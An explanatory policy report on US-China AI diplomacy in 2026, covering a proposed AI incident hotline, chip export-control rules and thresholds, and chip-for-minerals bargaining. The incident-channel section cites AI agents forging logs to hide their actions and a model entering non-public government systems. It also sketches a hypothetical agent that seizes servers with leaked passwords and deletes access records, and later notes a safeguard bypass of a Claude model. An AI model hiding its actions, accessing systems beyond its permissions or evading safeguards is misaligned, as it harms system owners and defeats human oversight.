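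It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. The presidents discussed AI that month, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments could reasonably say they had kept the promise. But there is no clear public record of officials working through an agenda in a separate session. Neither government has published the alert procedures that Bessent had expected them to discuss in Shenzhen.

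### How an incident channel would work

Some people have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. Setting up a line is easier than agreeing on how to use it, and by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. To be useful, the channel would have to connect six steps, and it could fail at any of them.

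1. Somebody notices that an AI system has done something it should not have. This may take days, because agents can hide their actions, as the OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face when they forged logs. The company then has to tell its own government.
2. Officials judge whether the event qualifies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether an intrusion with no known victims was worth a call to Beijing.
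3. They decide what to disclose. The other country needs to know when the event began, which systems it may affect and how to block it. Companies will want to protect their trade secrets, and intelligence agencies will not want to reveal how they detect intrusions.
4. A duty officer contacts a named counterpart. Both desks need staff at all hours, interpreters and a way to prove that a message is genuine. They also need a second line in case the incident has damaged the first.
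5. The other side replies. It confirms that it has received the warning, compares the details with its own records and asks questions. It also has to get the warning quickly to whoever is considering retaliation.
6. Both sides follow up. The sender reports when it has stopped the system and, later, what went wrong. The two governments can then adjust their threshold for the next case.

The second step is the hardest to settle in advance. If the threshold is low, each government will receive many warnings about minor faults and may stop reading them carefully. If it is high, officials will spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about whether it is serious enough to report. A list of examples would probably help more than a definition. For instance, the two governments could agree to always report an AI system that gets into the other country's power grid, even if it does no damage.

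### When an accident looks like an attack

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou leaves an AI agent running overnight on a long calculation. The agent runs short of computing power, finds leaked passwords and uses them to take over other people's servers. One of these belongs to a company that operates a gas pipeline in Texas. The agent makes room for its work by deleting files, including the records of who has logged in. The operators can no longer see the pressure in their pipes, so they shut the pipeline down in the same week that the Chinese navy is holding an exercise near Taiwan.

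American investigators would find an intrusion from China, missing records and a stopped pipeline while Chinese warships were at sea, all of which would fit a deliberate attack. In Hangzhou, engineers would stop the agent the next morning, but the company would consult its lawyers for a day before telling the regulator. Officials in Beijing would then debate whether a shutdown with no injuries was serious enough to report, and whether a warning would be taken as an admission of guilt. By the time they called, the Americans would have been planning a response for a day and a half, and the explanation would sound to them like an excuse.

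The same warning would be far more convincing if it arrived within a few hours and included the network addresses the agent had used. American investigators could check those addresses against their own records and see whether the pattern fitted a program looking for spare computers. They still couldn't be certain, because a government that had deliberately attacked the pipeline could send the same message as cover. Honest reports about small incidents over several years would make a warning about a large one easier to believe, so the two governments have good reason to start using the channel before an emergency.

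### What the military hotlines suggest

The United States and China have had military hotlines for years, but the main difficulty has been getting calls answered. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his counterpart. The Pentagon said China declined the call. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

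American officials tend to think a hotline should be used most when relations are worst. Chinese officials have often treated calls as a part of the relationship that they can withhold in protest. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that reliable crisis lines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

That last objection applies less to AI accidents. A runaway agent can do damage in either country, so a government that ignores a warning may harm its own country's hospitals or banks. But a government might still not reply, especially if the incident coincides with a dispute over Taiwan. The two governments could reduce that risk by having technical staff run the channel with standing permission to reply, so that nobody needs a minister's approval to confirm that a message has arrived.

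The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The published text does not say how this would connect to the AI channel. That connection would matter in the Texas example because the people who knew about the agent and the people watching the warships would work in different buildings.

### Where the two agendas overlap

Most of what the two governments agreed in 2026 came from parts of each side's agenda that the other could accept without giving up much. Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is close to what Bessent had been asking for. Bessent's phrase about human judgment is also close to Xi's about human control. But the Chinese phrase has broader meanings, so the two governments may mean different things, which would become clear only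 when officials try to write rules.

The incident channel could also deal with loss of control. Officials could send an alert about an agent that has escaped from a test without agreeing on whether runaway AI threatens humanity. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described might also make an escape less likely, but China has not publicly promised to take part. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, thinks cooperation could begin with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those.

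The United States wants to keep the bilateral dialogue from growing into global rules, and China wants to keep it from replacing the UN. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A few days after the summit, a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China was willing to continue it but repeated that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). For now, both positions allow a modest bilateral arrangement.

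### Who could carry the work forward

Bessent and He Lifeng have the political authority to keep the talks going, but their staffs are not the obvious choice to assess a misbehaving AI model in an overnight emergency. In the United States, CAISI could do that. The government's cybersecurity agency would be a sensible place for the American duty desk because it already deals with attacks on pipelines and power companies. The Treasury could still settle disputes and report to Trump.

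China's nearest equivalent for handling incidents is the Cyberspace Administration, because it already regulates the companies that would have to report an accident. The foreign ministry's arms control department could work on defining an incident. No single Chinese body is in charge of testing, so an exchange of testing methods would probably involve several state-backed laboratories. Any agreement about military decisions would have to go to the two countries' defence ministries, since trade officials have little authority to make commitments for the armed forces.

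This division of work would also protect the channel from the trade talks. If the trade teams keep running it, either government could suspend it to protest something unrelated. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will also take up their attention. If technical agencies run the duty desks, staff can keep exchanging test messages even if that meeting goes badly.

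## How chip export controls work and what they have done to Chinese AI

The United States limits China's access to AI chips through licensing rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised repeatedly since October 2022. The rules cover the chips, the machines and memory that chipmakers need, and, since November 2026, chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet. As a result, China owns a small share of the world's AI compute. But Chinese companies release models only months behind the best American ones, and Huawei now faces much less foreign competition at home.

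### How BIS defines a controlled chip

BIS keeps a list of goods that need a licence for certain destinations. AI chips have their own entry on it. A second entry covers computers and circuit boards that contain those chips, so a seller can't avoid the rules by putting the chip in a server first. The main test is a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

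The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works with. Many AI chips can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives them the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets, and any speed gained by skipping zeros doesn't count.

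The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this formula after exporters complained that the bureau's earlier measure did not define an "operation". Under the rule, a data-centre chip faces the strictest controls if its TPP is 4,800 or more, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

A buyer could get round a limit on single chips by wiring many smaller ones together, so BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is treated the same as a large one if its density is at least 5.92. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* also describes a lower tier, which covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips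 for gaming computers and other uses outside data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS published the 2023 rule. The H200 is a much faster chip that it sells worldwide. The calculation for each, from published specifications, is as follows:

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 148 | 989 |
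| TPP | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 |
| Compared with the 4,800 threshold | About half | 3.3 times |
| Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,800 |

The H20 also falls just outside the lower tier. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 limit, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 limit. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to stay under the limits.

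In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the bandwidth of its memory or of its links to other chips. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a company, even if the chip is under every published limit.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read data from the memory beside it. It matters most when a company is running a finished model. To generate each word, or piece of a word, the chip has to read the parameters the model is using, and it often spends more time reading them than calculating with them.

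A chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters has to read 70 gigabytes from memory for each piece of text it generates. At 4,000 gigabytes per second, an H20 can do that at most 57 times a second, compared with about 69 for an H200. By this measure the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast, although its TPP is 6.7 times as high. The H200's lead grows when a chip answers many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them and its speed then depends more on calculation. Training also depends more on calculation. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training a frontier model but a fairly good one for running it.

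This distinction has become more important as companies use more compute to run models that reason at length or work as agents. BIS now uses both measures. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it will consider sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also names, is just below the TPP limit, at about 20,900.

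### When a sale needs a licence

Exporters need a licence to send a controlled chip to China, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there, even if the buyer's own offices are elsewhere. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo. For most of these sales BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning that it will refuse a licence unless there is an unusually good reason to grant one.

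In January 2026 BIS left the thresholds alone but dropped that presumption for some exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The exporter has to show that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the sale will not use up factory capacity that they need;
- the total performance shipped to China will be no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product;
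- the buyer has proper security, will keep out military users and will name customers in China and certain other countries who would use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment in the United States.

The cap is fairly generous, since it allows China one H200 for every two that American customers have received. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

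Oddly, the policy can be stricter about a shipment to Malaysia than one to China. Suppose a Chinese internet company wants a server with eight H200s. If Nvidia ships it from the United States to the company's data centre in Shanghai, officials will consider the application on its merits. If a dealer in Singapore sells the same server to the company's subsidiary in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS reserved the easier treatment for chips shipped from the United States, where an American laboratory can check them first.

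### How the rules reach goods made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. They come under American law partly because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule treats certain foreign goods as American if the manufacturer used American technology or software to make them, or made them in a plant that relies on equipment derived from either. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers most AI chips in the world, including those of companies with no American owners.

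This works only if a factory knows what it is making. In 2024, analysts found parts made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei was already under American restrictions. TSMC had apparently made them for a different customer. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for factories and companies that package finished chips. A factory has to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise, for example by showing that BIS has approved the designer. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways designers from certain countries can overcome that presumption.

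### Chips and the machines that make them

Controls on finished chips limit how much compute a Chinese company can buy now, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips China can make later. The equipment rules cover machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, deposit thin layers of material or etch them away, and related software and know-how. BIS also restricts Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with non-American equipment.

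These controls take longer to have an effect, because a machine that a Chinese factory bought in 2021 still works as long as the factory can get parts and repairs. But lacking one machine can hold up a whole factory for years, and the machines are much harder to smuggle than chips. The United States also depends more on its allies for these controls, because the most advanced printing machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and Japanese companies make other essential tools.

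High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor, falls between the two kinds of control. Without this memory, Huawei can design a fast processor but can't supply it with data quickly enough. BIS restricted sales of the memory to China in December 2024.

### The main rules since 2022

Most of the later rules closed a gap that companies had found in an earlier one:

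- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on AI chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. A chip could escape if its links to other chips were slow enough, so Nvidia slowed the links on two powerful chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.
- October 2023: BIS made processing performance enough to bring a chip under control, which caught both products. It tightened the equipment rules the same day in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
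- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and applied American law to more foreign-made goods. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) counts eight new entries on the control list and eight revised ones.
- January 2025: Besides the checks on factories, the Biden administration set out its plan for worldwide chip licensing in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have controlled the parameters of some closed models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
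- January 2026: BIS began considering sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access to chips and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

The overall trend is towards stricter controls, but the January 2026 rule went the other way.

### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them. A data centre in Malaysia, for instance, could buy the chips legally and sell their computing time to a customer in Beijing without the chips ever entering China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out to stop this by controlling the chips in the data centre instead of the rental contract.

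An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents "a significant volume of computing power", directly or through someone else. Officials will judge applications case by case. The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

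"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H200s, while companies train frontier models on clusters of tens of thousands of chips. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a unit, so a Chinese company could presumably still rent 500 H200s in each of several unconnected centres. It would struggle to train one very large model on them, but could run finished models for customers.

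BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop, because it does not see the same security threat in them. Chinese companies run some of the world's largest such systems. The exemption will be hard to police because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, and a data centre operator would have to know quite a lot about the customer's work to notice.

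The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. BIS warned that it might impose import restrictions or tighter chip limits on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

Parts of the rule may change. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rental arrangements open to challenge. The rule appears not to reach a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written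 the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual because BIS normally writes the chip controls itself.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

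The order could apply inside the United States because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", according to its letter, as quoted in Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, though Mythos 5 remained available only to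 selected organisations.

Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the danger was small. But if it was right about Kimi, foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 could have used a Chinese model for the same task.

The episode shows how a control on models differs from a control on chips. BIS can publish a chip's performance limit, and customs officers can count the boxes shipped. But a company can give someone in another country access to a model in seconds, and the model's capabilities may change when a user finds a new way to prompt it. The government can at least cut off access to a closed model quickly, but it can't do that with an open-weight model people have already downloaded.

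### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, down from earlier levels and less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned. By another Epoch AI estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Together they had about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

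*Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG that draws on Epoch AI data, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15 per cent, as the UN's scientific panel did. Epoch AI's own estimate is 5 per cent. The estimates probably differ because they count different things. The 5 per cent figure is based on sales of the leading chips, regardless of who bought them or where they were installed. Surveys of large computer clusters depend on what companies and governments disclose, and one Epoch AI survey dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. The 5 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how much computing power China owns.

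Neither estimate shows how much compute Chinese companies can use, because they can rent chips as well as own them. China's share can also fall while its total compute grows quickly, if American companies buy even faster.

Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Within that range, smuggling could be a minor source of China's advanced chips or one of its main ones. The estimate covers only 2024, before BIS added the checks on factories and the licences for countries such as Malaysia.

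### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In September 2026, Somala and Bye estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, since export controls restrict the most important ways it could grow.

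Huawei is due to start selling its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the chip would still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei has been working around its weaknesses by making its own memory and linking large numbers of chips into one system. Linking helps to make up for slow chips, though it usually uses more electricity, and it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

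Chinese chipmakers look much stronger by their share of the home market. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company acknowledged that reliable figures for Nvidia's share were hard to find. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and a smaller rival, Cambricon, were set to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that some analysts expect Chinese companies to reach that share.

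These figures are compatible with Somala and Bye's estimate, because a company can dominate a market that its main competitor has largely left and still be unable to make enough chips to meet demand. Market share doesn't measure the total compute produced, which is what limits Chinese AI developers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

US officials estimate that Chinese models are three to eight months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. An anonymous website, *US vs China*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in 2023. The 2023 figures probably came from several tests, so the fall may partly reflect a change in what Stanford measured. Scores also become similar once most good models can pass a test. Months are a more useful measure, though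 nobody can date a model's abilities exactly.

Chinese developers can stay close to American ones with much less compute, partly because they can copy what worked from published research and skip many of the failed experiments that the leading companies ran. Distillation may help as well. China can also concentrate its best chips in a few companies, while American companies divide theirs among many products.

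But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Two countries could have equally good models, with one able to run a million copies and the other fifty thousand. The second country would do less research with AI and serve fewer customers, and it might have to charge more. Comparing the countries' best models would show almost none of this, so the small gap between the leading American and Chinese models is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

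### The case that controls slow China

The best argument that the controls work is that Chinese companies have tried to get round them and China's share of the world's compute has fallen. Companies have rented chips in South-East Asia, and buyers in China have obtained smuggled ones, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough good chips at home. The fall in China's share also has a clear mechanism, because Huawei has difficulty buying the advanced equipment and memory it needs to make AI chips.

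On this view, even a temporary delay is worthwhile. It keeps American developers at the frontier for longer and leaves China with fewer chips for military work such as designing weapons and planning operations. The reason BIS originally gave for the controls was to limit this military work. In 2023 BIS also argued that it had chosen "gateway items" that China needed but did not make. If it chose well, Chinese factories can't simply make more to meet demand.

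The weak point in this argument is that China might have a small share of compute even without the controls, because American cloud companies have spent enormous sums on data centres. To show how much of the gap comes from the controls, researchers would need to estimate what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought, and separate the effect of American restrictions from that of Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips.

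### The case that controls speed up self-sufficiency

Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's were faster and most AI software already ran on them. The controls sent customers to Huawei by leaving them few other options. Those customers pay for Huawei's research, report faults and write software for its chips. Huawei has since sped up its plans for new chips and is looking for buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt. If it becomes a serious exporter, the United States will have helped to create a competitor and lost some of its leverage over China.

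American officials saw this risk early. In 2023, a company told BIS that the controls had significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of materials. BIS accepted that Chinese companies might "try to fill potential new voids in the market" and said it would watch developments and adjust the controls.

This argument also lacks a comparison with what China would have done without the controls, since Beijing was already spending heavily to become less dependent on foreign chips years before the first rule. The argument is stronger for finished chips than for equipment. Blocking Nvidia's chips removes Huawei's best competitor without stopping Huawei from making more chips. Blocking chipmaking equipment also gives Chinese toolmakers new customers, but it holds back the chip factories that Huawei needs. Selling China more chips while keeping the equipment controls would, in theory, weaken demand for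 Huawei's products without helping it produce them. It would also immediately give Chinese AI developers more compute, which the chip controls are meant to prevent.

Both cases can be right, because the controls could leave China short of compute until 2028 but with a stronger chip industry in 2032. The evidence for a shortage is currently stronger than the evidence for faster self-sufficiency, because Huawei's gains have so far been much clearer in domestic sales than in total output. But if the industry needs ten years to develop, little progress would be visible after four years.

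### Which measurements would help to decide

The most useful figure would be the total compute Chinese companies can use, including rented and smuggled chips. If it keeps falling as a share of the world's total, the controls are probably still having an effect. Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's matters more than Huawei's share of the Chinese market. If that ratio rose from one twenty-fifth to one tenth in two years, the argument about self-sufficiency would look much stronger.

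Such a success would be temporary if Huawei had used stockpiled foreign memory and machines bought before the rules tightened, but chips made with Chinese memory and Chinese machines would suggest that American leverage was running out.

Prices would give quicker evidence. When compute is scarce in China, companies there should pay more per hour than foreign companies to rent the same kind of chip, and smugglers should be able to charge a high premium. If those premiums disappeared while the controls stayed in place, Chinese supply would probably have caught up with demand. Refusals to buy the H200 would be harder to interpret, because a company might prefer Huawei's chips or be doing what Beijing wants.

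The February 2027 deadline could be a useful test. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on data centres abroad, while others mostly use chips they own. If the first group starts releasing weaker models, or takes longer to release them, while the second continues as before, that would be good evidence that access to American chips still makes a difference. If both groups continue at the same pace, either the lost compute mattered less than American officials believe or the companies have found another way to replace it.

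## How chip controls have figured in US-China bargaining

Since 2025 the United States has paused or loosened several technology controls in deals with China. In return it has received rare earths, lower Chinese tariffs and a promised share of Nvidia's sales. Neither government has publicly traded chip access for a commitment on AI safety. They have held AI talks alongside the bargaining over chips and minerals, sometimes in the same week and with the same officials, so the talks and the bargaining look more closely connected than the evidence supports.

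### Biden's refusal to bargain

The Biden administration regarded chip controls as a security measure and refused to trade them for anything. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said in April 2023 that the United States would not compromise on security even when it hurt the American economy. That August the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, agreed to regular meetings at which American officials would explain how they enforced the controls, but she ruled out negotiating over them. Officials repeated this position before the Geneva talks in 2024.

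China therefore could not win relief from the chip controls by cooperating on AI. Xi joined the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, but the United States did not ease the controls, and 16 days later BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory.

Beijing replied the next day with an order that Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) summarises. In principle, Chinese companies could no longer sell the United States dual-use goods (civilian and military) related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Graphite exports faced stricter checks. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need several of these materials, so China could now offer to ease the restrictions in negotiations.

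### How the H20 became a bargaining item

In April 2025 each government restricted something the other needed. In response to Trump's new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The magnets go into car motors, missiles and factory machines. Ford soon had to close a Chicago plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

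The United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. According to Fudan University, Nvidia could not deliver about $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and the restrictions could cost it up to $8 billion in the next.

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. Between the meetings, the United States also restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government would let it sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the decision to the agreement on magnets, and Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that his team had used in both rounds.

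This was a clear break with Biden's policy. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales, although the payment does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. The administration's better argument was that the H20 was weak enough to sell and would keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's products.

Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the H20. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials pressed companies to choose Chinese chips. The deal, which did not involve AI safety, had given the United States faster mineral licences in exchange for allowing H20 sales, but China made little use of that permission.

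### The rare-earth truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by them, a change lawyers call the affiliates rule. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls. These covered some goods made in other countries with Chinese materials, much as American rules cover chips made in Taiwan. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and said he saw no reason to meet Xi.

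The two presidents met anyway, in Busan on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year and cut its tariffs. China suspended its October rare-earth controls for the same period, promised to buy more American farm goods, and soon afterwards paused its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. The main American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment stayed in place. The presidents made no commitments about the risks of AI.

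The affiliates rule lasted six weeks. Chinese officials had complained about export controls for three years with little effect, and could reasonably conclude that withholding minerals worked better.

The United States got less from the truce than it expected. IANS cites a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of American imports of the rare-earth compounds and metals that China restricted in April 2025. These imports averaged 76.8 tonnes a month before the restrictions and 19.3 tonnes, about 75 per cent less, under the truce between November 2025 and September 2026. The April licensing rules stayed in force, so Beijing could approve shipments slowly without openly breaking the agreement. In September 2026 a senior American official said China's performance had "not been up to par", according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi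 summit* (2026).

Even so, both sides extended the truce, which was due to expire in November, until 10 January 2027. Bessent announced the extension on 23 September, during Xi's visit to Washington. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as hoping for "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He also complained that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but not enough of other farm products.

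The formal steps followed on 9 November. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that China continued to suspend a 24 per cent tariff, port fees on American ships, and restrictions on 27 American companies and other organisations. The United States extended its pause of the affiliates rule and of its own measures against Chinese shipping. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that China also extended its pause on rare-earth controls.

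### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue. The change followed trade negotiations, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Nvidia agreed to pay the US government its share, but neither government has named anything China gave in return for the change.

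By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, later put the limit at 100,000. Together, the companies could therefore have bought between 750,000 and a million chips.

Very few of the licensed chips arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips over the summer. A September headline still said that no chips had shipped (Stan, 2026, *Trump and Xi already talked AI guardrails once this year*). That was slightly out of date, but nearly all the licensed chips were still outside the Chinese mainland.

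### Why so few chips reached the mainland

American conditions caused some of the early delay. BIS did not publish its licensing policy until January 2026, and the Commerce Department then had to approve individual buyers. The testing requirement also gave Beijing grounds to object, because it carried a risk of tampering. Fudan University complained that American officials blamed the delay on Chinese reluctance and ignored how much their own conditions had contributed.

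That complaint was easier to defend in May than in November. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Nvidia or its distributors had presumably met the American conditions, but large-scale imports still needed Beijing's approval.

The chips probably ended up in Hong Kong because of how the two governments' rules overlap. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence to sell to China can cover a delivery to Hong Kong. But Hong Kong has its own customs border, and Chinese regulators told companies they could ship the chips there. James (2026) explained in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance to stay off the mainland.

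China now rations American chips much as the United States does, with officials approving imports case by case. In July they reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. The Financial Times attributed this to the growth of domestic chipmakers. Fear of tampering may also matter, but by itself it would not explain well why China would let in 10,000 chips for each of several large internet companies.

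Chinese technology companies want more Nvidia chips. In October a dealer in mainland China was asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. Trump said in May that China had not approved H200 purchases "because they chose not to". By the autumn that was mostly true of the government, but not of the technology companies.

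### What Beijing asked for at the 2026 summits

There is no public record of Xi asking Trump for a particular chip. After the May summit in Beijing, Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said the subject had not come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that". Speculation about a deal had grown when Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joined the trip at the last minute.

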